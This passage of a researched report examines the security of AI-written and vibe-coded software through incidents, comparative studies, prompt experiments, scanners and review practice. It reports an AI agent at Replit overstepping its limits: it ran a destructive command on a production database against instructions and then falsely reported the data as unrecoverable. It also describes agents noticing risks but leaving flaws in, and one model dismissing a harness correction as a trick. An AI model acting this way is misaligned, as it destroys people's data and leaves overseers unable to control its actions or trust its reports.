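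Chat histories are an unusual thing to leak, and vibe coding makes them more revealing because a user who pastes in error messages may include a key or a customer's details. The user might later remove the key from the application but forget that it is still in the chat. The argument that Lovable's customers are responsible for protecting their own data is much weaker here than in the dispute over the CVE entry, because no customer could have written a rule to protect Lovable's own records.

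### Replit: an agent that deleted the data

In the best-known vibe-coding accident of 2025, an AI agent deleted data but did not expose any to strangers. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, spent part of July building an application with Replit's agent and wrote about it publicly every day. After a little over a week, the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies from the application's production database, which held the real data.

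Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without permission. It ran the destructive command anyway, then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered the records by returning the database to an earlier state.

The agent also generated an apology saying it had panicked. News reports repeated this claim widely, but it is not evidence of what went wrong. A language model asked to explain a mistake generates a plausible explanation, and people who delete databases often say they panicked.

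The technical failure was simpler. The agent had permission to change the production database, and the only safeguard was an instruction in a conversation. In most software companies, programmers work on a copy that contains test data, and a separate, controlled process applies changes to the real database. A programmer who runs the wrong command on the copy loses only a few hours of work. Masad called the deletion unacceptable, and Replit began to separate test and production databases automatically. It also worked on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

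The Replit deletion was a different kind of failure from those in the scans. The danger came from the agent's own actions while it was working, whereas the program that an agent wrote for Moltbook lacked a restriction and was exposed to visitors later. The deletion could have happened even if the finished code was flawless, so an audit of Lemkin's application would not have predicted it. Row-level security would not have prevented it either, since an agent that administers a database can normally bypass those rules. Limited permissions, a separate copy for development, and backups that the agent can't delete would offer more protection.

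A count of "vibe-coding security incidents" that includes both Moltbook and Replit therefore mixes two risks with different remedies. In both cases, though, a written instruction was a poor substitute for a restriction that the system enforces.

### Tea: a leak that people blamed on vibe coding

Tea is an app in which women share warnings about men they have dated. In July 2025, users of the message board 4chan found that anyone could download files from one of the app's storage areas. About 72,000 images leaked. Some 13,000 were selfies and identity documents that women had sent in to prove who they were, and the rest came from posts, comments and messages. Closing the storage area could not undo the leak, because strangers had already copied the images and published them.

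Many people online immediately blamed vibe coding. That seemed plausible because the company was young, its app had suddenly become popular, and the files were in Firebase, a hosted Google service that beginners often use and that exposes data if its access rules are missing.

The dates make this explanation unlikely. Tea said the files came from an old storage system and belonged to people who had signed up before February 2024, a year before Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding". At that time, AI tools could complete lines of code and write short programs, but they were not good enough to build and maintain an app while its owner ignored the code. A programmer could have copied an insecure setting from a chatbot, but there is no public evidence of that.

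Days later, the news site 404 Media reported a second exposure, of more than 1.1 million private messages, some of them only a week old. Because some messages were that recent, their dates don't rule out AI-written code as the cause, but nobody outside the company knows whether a person or an AI wrote that part of the app.

Linking a leak to vibe coding requires evidence of how the software was built. For Moltbook, that evidence is the founder's own statement. The applications in the Lovable and Grok scans contain traces of the platform that built them, but these traces don't show whether anyone read the code. For Tea, the only evidence is that its mistake resembles those that AI tools make.

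The type of mistake alone is weak evidence that AI was involved, because people made these mistakes in large numbers without it. In a study that IAPP summarizes, the security company Check Point found more than 2,000 mobile apps leaking users' data through badly configured Firebase databases. One was a shopping app with over 10 million downloads, and another was a logo-design app that had leaked 130,000 usernames, email addresses and passwords.

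## Whether AI-written code is less secure than code written by people

To show that AI makes software less secure, a study has to compare AI-written programs with similar software that people wrote without AI. A list of insecure AI-written programs isn't enough, because people make basic security mistakes too. They left databases open long before an AI tool could build an app, and they published about 11 million passwords, keys and other secrets on GitHub in 2021, when AI wrote very little code, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*.

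Comparisons so far have had mixed results. A 2022 experiment and two company reports found more security problems in code written with AI. Newer experiments, and two large studies that compared AI-written and human-written code from the same projects, found little difference or a small advantage for AI. But these studies mostly examined the work of people who can program, so they are weak evidence about vibe coding by people who can't.

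### What a fair comparison requires

The audit of 200 applications had no human-written sample, and *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that security benchmarks usually lack one too. Some benchmarks have a human failure rate of 100% by design. SusVibes, for example, consists of features that a programmer once implemented insecurely. An agent that gets most of them wrong may seem bad at writing secure code, or better at it than those programmers, but neither conclusion is reliable.

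Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, describe an earlier study that gave Copilot tasks in which people had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced the same vulnerability in about a third of cases. The study left out tasks that people had done safely, so this result doesn't show that Copilot is three times as safe as a person.

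Even when researchers have code from both AI models and people, the tasks can differ. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) discusses a study of more than 500,000 code samples in which the models received a description and a function header taken from the finished human code, so they started from a different task than the programmers had. In another study, one person wrote all of the human code.

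Experiments can show whether a tool makes a given programmer's code less secure. Studies of public projects examine more realistic code, but any difference they find may come from who used AI and what they built with it.

### Experiments on programmers with and without AI

In the best-known experiment, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022) analyzed the work of 47 people, mostly students. They gave 33 of them an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early model that shares only its name with today's coding agent. The other 14 worked without AI, and everyone could search the web.

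The group with the assistant wrote less secure code in four of the five tasks. In the task of adding a student to a database, 36% of this group wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the group without it. The groups were small, and the 7% was one person. Across all five tasks, after adjusting for the participants' backgrounds, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

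Participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, in every task. Searching the web less may have contributed to their mistakes. The assistant often suggested software libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure, and a person who never opens the documentation won't see the warning.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found much less cause for concern. They had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, and students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one. In the AI group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written themselves. The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Perry and colleagues also found no clear difference between the groups in their only C task.

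Both used models that are now more than four years old. In a newer and larger experiment, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, asked 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to add registration, login and a list of personal links to a website. One group had no AI, one had the free version of Google's Gemini and one had the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security and checked each working solution for five flaws:

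| Share of working solutions with the flaw | Without AI | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe password storage | 40% | 19% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 10.5% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 75.5% |
| Forged requests from another website | 96% | 94.5% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 84% |

Developers without AI scored an average of 1.81 out of 5, those with free Gemini 2.07, and those with paid Gemini 2.26. These differences were not statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed a small effect. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

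Even without AI, paid developers who knew that security mattered stored passwords unsafely in two fifths of their working solutions. A similar failure rate in an AI benchmark would therefore not by itself mean that AI is worse than the people it replaces.

Mousavi and colleagues reached a similar result with 44 professional developers, who each did one security task with Copilot and a different one without it. Copilot helped them finish the tasks. On the harder one, connecting a program to a Gmail account, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no solution in either group was fully secure, and Copilot made no significant difference to security.

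A program that doesn't work exposes nobody's data, but a company would probably put those ten extra working programs into use. AI can therefore increase the number of insecure programs in use even if each working program is no less secure than before.

### Two company reports: pull requests and leaked secrets

CodeRabbit and GitGuardian both reported that AI-written code has more problems than code written by people. Both companies benefit if customers worry about AI-written code, because CodeRabbit sells an AI tool that reviews code and GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked secrets.

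CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI help with 150 that did not. The first group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request, 1.7 times the second group's 6.45. Most of the issue categories, such as readability, naming and formatting, have little to do with security.

CodeRabbit wrote that security issues were "up to 2.74×" higher in AI-written code. This is the highest ratio for any one kind of security issue. Some articles report it as the ratio for cross-site scripting alone, and others as the ratio for all security issues. The second reading is wrong, because TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output* gives the overall ratio as 1.57.

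CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, not per line of code. If the AI pull requests were 1.7 times as long, their code could have had the same number of issues per line. The two groups may also have differed in their projects or their authors' experience. However, CodeRabbit acknowledges that some pull requests in the human group may have involved AI, which would make the measured gap too small.

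GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers public commits on GitHub in 2025. Of the commits that name Claude Code as a co-author, 3.2% leaked a secret, compared with a baseline of 1.5%. But GitGuardian states that the baseline is all public commits, so it includes AI-written commits as well as those written by people alone. It also includes documentation corrections and other small edits that would rarely contain a key.

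The size of the commits could explain much of this gap. Suppose a typical commit has a 1.5% chance of leaking a secret, and a commit twice as long has two independent chances. Then the longer one leaks a secret with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^2 \approx 3.0\%$$

which is almost the rate for Claude Code. AI commits do tend to be longer. In a small sample by Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines per commit, and people working on the same projects added 28.

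The kind of project probably matters too. A new application that connects to a payment company, a database and an AI service needs several keys, while a mature mathematics library may need none. Beginners may also be more likely than professionals both to use Claude Code and to publish a settings file by mistake, in which case they would leak more secrets whether or not they used AI.

Leaked secrets are dangerous whoever wrote the commits, but the figures don't show that a programmer who starts using Claude Code will leak twice as many.

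### Comparisons within the same projects

Two university studies reduced these problems by taking their human-written code from projects that also contained AI-written code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. A program searched the added code for suspicious patterns, such as a password written into a line, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Passwords and keys appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones.

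Claude Code did worse than people, with suspicious patterns in 9.5% of its pull requests and passwords or keys in 3.3%. But Kraishan had only 241 of its pull requests to search, and their median length was 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people's. Codex made about 59% of the agents' pull requests in the search, so the agents' good average mostly describes Codex. People may also have given agents simpler jobs.

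Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared individual pieces of code:

1. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment described.
2. For each piece of AI code, they looked for up to two pieces of human code from the same project, in the same language and of similar length.
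3. They took the human code from before the project's first known use of AI, but after the project had stopped growing quickly.
4. They ran CodeQL, a tool that searches for known kinds of error, on both groups.

CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. Roughly half of the alerts concerned unused code, which is rarely dangerous. High-risk alerts were almost equally common, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for AI code and 0.52 for human code. Results varied by language, and AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in JavaScript, the main language of web applications.

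| Comparison | What was counted | AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Issues of any kind per pull request | 10.83 | 6.45 |
| GitGuardian | Commits that leaked a secret | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Kraishan | Pull requests with a password or key | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Mao and colleagues | High-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.514 | 0.52 |

The two university studies have better comparison groups, but they can't settle the question for vibe coding, because programmers who label a function as AI-written and keep it in an established project have probably read it. Older human code is also an imperfect standard because, as *Agent or Human?* (2026) points out, people's habits may have changed after AI assistants arrived.

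A more serious problem is that both studies used automatic searches, which rarely detect a missing ownership check. Broken access control was the largest group of flaws in the audit of deployed applications, so AI code could do well in both studies and still show Ben's medical record to Ana. CodeRabbit did report more insecure object references, the same mistake, in AI pull requests, but its comparison is much weaker. Nobody has yet combined a good comparison group with a thorough check of access control.

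### Why more CVEs don't mean a higher rate

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology counted 6 new publicly reported vulnerabilities (CVEs) introduced by AI tools in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. By March 24, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 cases since May 2025, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

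Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains how the lab traces vulnerabilities to AI-written code. The researchers start from the commit that fixed a vulnerability and use the project's history to find the commit that introduced it. They look for an AI tool's signature in that earlier commit, and language models then check whether the AI-written code caused the vulnerability. This is good evidence about individual cases, and the researchers are not selling a security product.

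The monthly CVE count rose almost sixfold, but whether AI code became more dangerous also depends on how much of it there was. Suppose AI tools made 600,000 commits in one month and 3.5 million two months later. At a constant rate of one CVE per 100,000 commits, the count would rise from 6 to 35.

Those commit numbers are invented, but AI use did grow very quickly in that period. Khosravani and Mockus found that in projects with at least one AI-labelled commit, the share of such commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The CVE count can't be divided directly by this share, because a vulnerability reported in March may have entered the code months earlier. Even so, growing AI use could account for much of the rise in CVEs.

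The count also depends on who searches for flaws and in which projects. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech team discussed an earlier total of 74 cases. Around 20 confirmed cases were in a single project, OpenClaw, which had more than 300 security advisories. More people look for flaws in a famous project, so the same flaws can go unreported for years in an obscure one.

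Comparing the AI cases with all reported vulnerabilities is misleading in the opposite direction. The 78 AI cases are less than 0.2% of the 46,831 advisories the team scanned, but people did not necessarily write the vulnerable code in the rest. The researchers could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories, and many AI-written commits have no signature. Zhao estimated that the true number of AI cases was 5 to 10 times as high and called the count a lower bound, not a ratio.

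Missing signatures also make it hard to compare tools. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits in data up to late 2025 but only 843 from Codex, although Codex had opened over 800,000 pull requests. Claude Code usually signs its commits, but the signature on Codex's work tends to disappear when a project accepts a pull request. Anyone who counts vulnerabilities by signature will therefore find more from Claude Code, even if the two tools are equally safe.

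### Whether AI code is harder to maintain

Code that is hard to understand is also hard to repair when someone reports a vulnerability. Borg and colleagues tested whether AI assistance makes code harder for other developers to extend, in an experiment with 151 participants. Some developers added a feature to a program with or without AI, and others then extended the result without AI. The later work did not differ significantly between the two kinds of code. This is evidence against the idea that AI-assisted code is generally harder for the next programmer to work with, though the experiment did not measure security.

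Evidence from public projects is mixed. Mao and colleagues found that AI-assisted code needed more changes over the following 90 days and took longer to stabilize. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to introduce later bugs. Borg and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of AI's own effect, but the public records cover a longer period and more kinds of software.

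### What a non-programmer would have used instead

All of these studies compare AI-written code with code written by a programmer. The piano teacher from the first section could not have written a booking site by hand, so the realistic alternatives were a paper diary or an existing booking service. A stranger on the internet can't read a paper diary. A booking service can have flaws, and one flaw could expose thousands of customers, but the service probably employs someone to look for them. Even if AI wrote code as secure as an average freelancer's, the parents' phone numbers could be less safe on the new site than in the diary.

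## Whether better prompts, stronger models and automatic checks help

If the piano teacher builds the booking site anyway, they could make it safer without reading the code, by rewording the request, switching to a stronger model or running an automatic check before publishing. Deng and colleagues tested different prompts and models in the part of their study that followed the audit.

### Seventy flaws, replayed

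The researchers picked 70 of the flaws from their audit, covering every cause except invented functions, which are hard to reproduce. They did the following for each flaw:

1. They returned the project to its state before the flaw appeared, either by going back one commit or by cutting out only the faulty code.
2. They wrote a request for the same feature that did not mention the security problem.
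3. They had an agent build the feature.
4. They checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw had come back.

The baseline was a short request in non-expert language to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing. Three attempts per flaw in each set-up gave 1,680 runs (70 flaws × 8 set-ups × 3 attempts).

| Set-up | Change from the baseline | Flaw returned (of 210 runs) | Share |
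|---|---|---|---|
| Production | The request adds that the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Hardened | The agent also gets a public set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Polished | The request adds "write well-structured code" | 48 | 22.9% |
| Self-check | The request adds "review your changes" | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | – | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
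| Weaker model | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed | The request gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code and adding security instructions both cut the rate by more than half. The first takes only a few words, which someone who knows nothing about security can add.

In 210 runs, the polished prompts prevented only six flaws and the self-check prompts only four, which could easily be chance. Agents also vary a lot between attempts. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and set-up, three identical runs did not all have the same outcome, so a user who gets a secure feature from a prompt can't assume that the same prompt will work next time.

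Moving from Luna to Terra, a stronger model, removed about a third of the flaws, but moving from Terra to Sol, which is stronger still, removed none. The experiment covers one family of models, so it doesn't show that progress has stopped in general.

The remedies also worked better against some causes than others. The security instructions cut the number of runs in which protections covered only part of a program from 4 in 30 to 1 in 30, but they didn't reduce unfinished temporary code, which still appeared in 6 of 21 runs. Asking for production-ready code didn't help when the user had requested something unsafe. The flaw occurred in 3 of 12 such runs, compared with 1 of 12 at baseline, though these numbers are too small to show that the prompt made things worse.

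### Why a detailed technical prompt did worse

The detailed prompt produced less safe code than the vague one, raising the rate for all seven causes. After reading the records of the runs, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agent followed technical instructions more literally, which left less room for its own judgment about security.

Two requests for the clinic's website show how this could happen. One is "let patients see their records". The other is "add the address `/api/records/:id`, look up the record with that number and return it as JSON". The second exactly describes the insecure code that let Ana read Ben's record, so an agent that follows it exactly will leave out the ownership check.

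This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately. Their detailed prompts may also have described the original design closely enough to lead the agent back to the same mistake. Either way, those prompts added technical detail without covering security, so the result is not a reason to leave access rules out of a prompt. Deng and colleagues advise users to give explicit security instructions but avoid technical details they don't fully understand.

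### From one feature to a whole application

A rate of 11% per feature is still a problem for an application with several risky features. Suppose there are five, each with an 11% chance of a flaw. The chance of at least one flaw is

$$1 - (1 - 0.11)^5 \approx 0.44$$

or 44%. At the baseline rate of 25.7%, it would be about 77%.

This calculation assumes the flaws are independent, and they may not be. An agent that omits one ownership check may be more likely to omit the next. Fewer applications would then have a flaw, but those that did would have more. The 11% is also probably too high for an ordinary feature, because all 70 cases had already gone wrong once. But many real applications have more than five features that need protection.

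### Noticing a risk without fixing it

In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned (21%), the agent acknowledged the risk but left the flaw in.

If the agents had fixed every risk they acknowledged, the overall rate would have fallen from 25.8% to 20.5%, a smaller improvement than asking for production-ready code produced. In the other 344 runs, the agent never mentioned the risk, so something else would have to find it.

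Deng and colleagues recommend that the harness refuse to finish a task while a known risk remains. A harness can do this with a hook, a program that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work and can block its next step. With a prompt, a developer can only ask the agent to be careful. Enforced checks like this are the exception, since most of the defenses Jha and colleagues surveyed depend on a model's judgment.

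### A paragraph of security requirements

Andročec tested a much more explicit prompt. Claude Code and Codex built 200 applications from neutral descriptions and another 200 from the same descriptions plus one paragraph of security requirements. The requirements included safe database queries, strong password storage and access control that limits users to their own data.

The scanners reported about 13.5 problems per application, down from 20. Both agents improved by about the same amount. High-severity problems in the code the agents wrote fell from 103 to 54. But the applications took longer to build, with Claude Code's median time rising from 3 minutes to almost 6.

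Adding the security paragraph to the prompt also made the applications bigger. They relied directly on about twice as many outside packages, and high-severity warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. Some of the added packages had no purpose. In 38 comparable pairs of applications whose descriptions mentioned no users, 36 of the applications built with the security paragraph included a package for sign-in or sessions, compared with 17 of those built without it.

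The choice of package explains most of the extra warnings. To store passwords, sessions or data, agents had added three packages that rely on outdated software for their installation. All 67 applications with at least one of these packages had high-severity package warnings. Twelve applications used only alternatives that don't need the outdated software, and none of them had such a warning. Andročec suggests naming the safer packages in the prompt, which is sensible but untested. Claude Code built 11 of the 12 applications, so the choice of agent may also account for some of the difference.

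Most of the problems that disappeared were missing security headers, loose cookie settings and insecure defaults. The scanners could not detect whether the agents had followed the instruction about users' own data, which matters most at the clinic. The replay experiment is better evidence on that point because people checked each result by hand.

### Code scanners can't find a rule that nobody wrote down

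Static analysis tools, the pattern scanners mentioned earlier, are fast, and many are free. They are suited to finding code that would be wrong in any application, such as the clinic's unsafe search box.

A missing check is harder for scanners to detect because it often leaves no pattern to match, as *SPLASH* (2026) points out. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an address that returns any invoice to anyone signed in. The code is a serious flaw if invoices are private and correct if they are shared documents. A scanner would need information about which the owner intended.

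Duarte and colleagues tested two leading scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 30 published access-control flaws in 25 open-source web applications. Neither scanner found any of them. Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings on the vulnerable versions, but only 66 marked the location of a flaw, and none of those described the flaw.

Scanners also make many mistakes on flaws they might be expected to find. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), human reviewers judged 61% of a set of AI-written samples secure. Semgrep's results matched the reviewers' judgments on 65% of the samples, and CodeQL's matched on 61%. Labeling every sample secure would have matched the reviewers as often as CodeQL did.

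Scanners did worst in *Broken by Default* (2026), which used a mathematical solver to prove that 90 flaws in AI-written code were real. Semgrep and another scanner, Bandit, together caught two of them, and CodeQL caught none. But most of the flaws were in C programs, so the result is weak evidence about how well scanners work on booking sites.

A programmer can add a project's own rules to some scanners, such as a rule that every query on the appointments table must include the patient's account. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), free tools without such rules together caught only 8 of 31 planted defects. But someone has to write the rules for each project, and a person who knows this rule is needed could ask the agent to enforce it.

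### Scanners for secrets and packages

Secret scanners search for text that resembles a password or key, and the share of secrets they find depends heavily on where they search. *IssueGuard* (2026) reports that the scanner TruffleHog found 94% of the secrets in GitHub issue reports, where people describe bugs, but only 55% of its alerts were real. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports that TruffleHog found 37% of 194 credentials exposed in live web applications, while SecretSifter, a scanner designed for live websites, found 78%.

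Whether a scanner detects a secret can depend on small differences in the surrounding text. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), TruffleHog missed every Amazon cloud key that stood alone in a file but found all of them when the file also contained the matching secret key. A scan with no alerts is therefore weak evidence that a project contains no secrets. A scanner that searches for the formats of real keys would also be likely to miss a guessable password such as `dev-secret`.

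A secret that has been found is still a risk until someone cancels it. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Dependency checks compare a project's outside packages with public records of versions and known vulnerabilities. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) builds one into the agent's harness. When an agent tries to add an outdated or nonexistent package, YUL blocks the change and, if the package is outdated, gives the agent the version to use. Blocking nonexistent packages matters because attackers can register a name that models often invent and publish malicious code under it.

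In 60 tasks, each repeated three times, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the valid runs without YUL, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. With YUL running, 93% of Claude's runs with an outdated choice ended on the newest version, as did 96% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's correction as an attempt to trick it, and in two runs it kept the old version.

The benefit for a typical vibe-coded website may be small. Neither model chose an outdated package version in any JavaScript or Python run, because the usual installation commands fetch the newest one. Most of the corrections were in Java projects and in automated build scripts on GitHub. The newest version is not always the safest. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package. A check that requires the newest version could steer an agent towards such a release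 until someone removes it.

### AI reviewers find more, if they work systematically

An AI reviewer can read the code and infer what the owner probably intended, which a pattern scanner can't do. But an agent that is just asked to look for problems may find few of them. When Duarte and colleagues asked one to audit the applications with the 30 access-control flaws, it found three of them. The applications had a median of 220 addresses to check, but the agent used an average of 59 of the 200 steps allowed per application, usually stopping because it considered the job finished.

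ABSENTIA, the researchers' own system, found 19 using the same model, so the difference came from the method. It first lists all the addresses in the application. For each one, an agent works out what rule the address should enforce, finds the code responsible, and tries to describe a request that would break the rule.

A second AI model confirmed only 51% of ABSENTIA's reports. A programmer can sort through them, but the clinic manager can't easily tell which ones are right. The system also has to infer the rules from code that may be wrong, so if every patient can read every record, the missing check might look deliberate.

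Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested reviewers on single changes instead of whole applications. They asked eight models to review 265 code changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into large projects such as Firefox. The best model, Grok 4.6, found 78% of the vulnerabilities, and the weakest found 32.5%. GPT-6 Sol found 76%, up from 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so stronger models helped here, even though Sol had been no better than Terra at avoiding flaws in the replay experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74%, and a review by it took less than two minutes and cost about 44 cents.

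In 68% of the misses, the AI reviewer reported a problem in the right file but described the wrong one. A programmer who followed that advice could fix something harmless and think the code was safe. Reviewers found nearly three quarters of the memory errors but only about half of the logic errors, and a missing ownership check is more like a logic error. The test used code in C, C++ and Rust, so the rates may differ for websites. It also gives no false alarm rate. The reviewers read a repaired version of each change too, but the researchers did not check whether warnings about anything other than the known flaw were correct.

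Products made for security reviews do not always find more flaws than general agents. OpenAI's Codex Security found a share of flaws 8.3 percentage points lower than the same model did in the ordinary Codex tool, mainly because Codex Security more often reported nothing. Anthropic's security harness found a share 7.7 points higher than ordinary Claude Code did, at about ten times the cost.

In the replay experiment, by contrast, asking the agent to review its changes barely helped. This may be because "review your changes" doesn't mention security, so the agent may have checked only that the feature worked. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra found 76% of the flaws in its own code in a separate review. The tasks and models were different, but a separate request that names the risk seems more promising than a few words at the end of the original prompt.

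### Checks before publication

Some mistakes arise only when a finished program goes online. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code because a packaging setting failed to exclude one file. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes a check, built after this leak, that inspects a project just before publication. It looks for exposed source code, private files, secrets, risky packages and bad packaging settings, and blocks publication if it finds too many problems.

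VibeGuard, an automatic check that blocks or passes software projects, found all 17 problems planted in eight small test projects. It raised two false alarms but correctly blocked or passed every project. Xie built both the tool and the test projects, and calls the detection rate an upper limit until someone tests it on real software. VibeGuard doesn't examine who may read which record, so it could pass a clinic website that never checks whether a record belongs to the user requesting it.

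Hosting platforms can run checks automatically. For example, the scanner that Palmer criticized runs before publication, according to Lovable's *Secure Vibe Coding*. Lovable introduced it in April 2025, according to the *statement on CVE 2025 48757* (2025), but long afterwards Crissy Field still found about 4,000 applications that appeared to leak private data. Some owners may have ignored warnings, and the scan may have prevented many other leaks. No one seems to have independently measured how many flaws such scans catch.

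Safe defaults work even when nobody recognizes the danger. Supabase's new default keeps new tables closed, and according to Abbi Labs it took effect for existing projects on October 30, as planned. Private-by-default publishing does the same for whole applications. If an application starts out public, its owner has to realize that the privacy setting needs changing, even if users can change it at any time with a single click, as one platform told Axios after the RedAccess scan.

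Private-by-default settings mainly protect against strangers. The clinic has to let its patients sign in, and once Ana has done so, the setting doesn't stop her from opening Ben's record.

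## How experienced programmers review AI-written software

Better prompts, scanners and safe defaults still leave mistakes for a person to find, such as the address that shows Ben's record to Ana. Experienced programmers who use agents mostly look for these mistakes themselves. They also try to prevent them by planning the work and giving the agent a little at a time.

### How professionals supervise an agent

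*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* is a study by Huang, Reyna and colleagues, mostly at Cornell and the University of California, San Diego. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of professional experience work for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers had chosen. They interviewed each developer afterward, and also surveyed 99 experienced developers found through AI-related projects on GitHub.

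Two of the 13 developers were only fixing bugs. The other 11 all controlled the design: eight wrote a plan themselves, two corrected the agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. The two longest plans had about 70 steps, but neither developer let the agent carry out more than six steps at once.

Nine developers, all working in their own field, carefully reviewed every change. Three others, working in unfamiliar fields, watched the agent's decisions and tried out the results but did not necessarily read the code. One of them was building a login system and tested it on the screen without reading the changes, although a missing check on the server would not be visible there. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing program. The study's title therefore describes developers working in their own field better than those outside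 it.

The survey respondents mentioned many tasks that they would or would not give to an agent:

| Kind of task | Called it suitable | Called it unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Prototypes and small projects | 12 | 0 |
| Planning the overall design | 13 | 23 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
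| Security-critical code | 2 | 5 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |

On the clinic's website, the calendar is simple, repetitive work, while deciding who may see the reason for a visit requires knowing the clinic and affects patients' privacy. The counts come from open-ended answers. Most respondents didn't mention security, so their opinions about it are unknown.

Huang and colleagues deliberately surveyed people who were likely to be enthusiastic about AI, and the 13 developers they observed may have reviewed more carefully because they were being watched. The study did not measure whether the reviewed code was secure. It is good evidence of how careful developers worked with the agents of 2025, but the researchers accept that better agents may since have reduced the need to read every line.

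### Nine steps for the clinic's website

Suppose the clinic manager hires such a programmer before any patient signs up. The steps below combine advice from OWASP, Supabase and the UK government's environment department (Defra) with precautions against the flaws and accidents described in earlier sections. Nobody has tested all these steps together.

| Step | Mistake it finds or limits |
|---|---|
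| 1. List the data and who may see it | Private data on a page open to anyone |
| 2. Write the access rules before the code | Precautions that the request left out |
| 3. Request every server address while logged out | Missing login checks |
| 4. Repeat each request from a second account | Missing ownership checks, and filtering done only in the browser |
| 5. Read the database rules | Tables open to anyone with the public key |
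| 6. Search the code and its history for secrets, and replace any found | Exposed keys and passwords |
| 7. Read changes to login, payment and permissions line by line | Protections that a repair removed, and unfinished checks |
| 8. Test on copies of the data | Damage to real records |
| 9. Keep backups the agent cannot reach | Permanent loss of records |

The programmer starts by asking the manager what the clinic stores and who needs it. The answers might be that patients see their own appointments, and that the receptionist sees everyone's times and phone numbers but not the reasons for visits. The programmer turns them into rules that both the manager and the agent can read:

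```text
1. Visitors who have not signed in see only the opening hours.
2. Patients read, book and cancel only their own appointments.
3. The receptionist reads and changes all appointments,
   but never sees the reasons for visits.
4. The site refuses everything else.
```

The last line is OWASP's "deny by default". If the programmer wrote the rules after the code, they might mistake whatever the code does for what the manager wanted. The rules avoid technical instructions because such instructions made agents' code less safe in Deng and colleagues' experiment. The programmer can save the rules in the standing instructions that the agent receives with every request, as 18 of the survey respondents did with their own rules.

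### Sending the requests that the site should refuse

The programmer next collects every server address from the code. Clicking through the pages would miss any address that no button uses. This command requests Ana's record without a browser or a sign-in, with `$SITE` standing for the address of a test copy of the website:

```sh
curl -i "$SITE/api/records/17"
```

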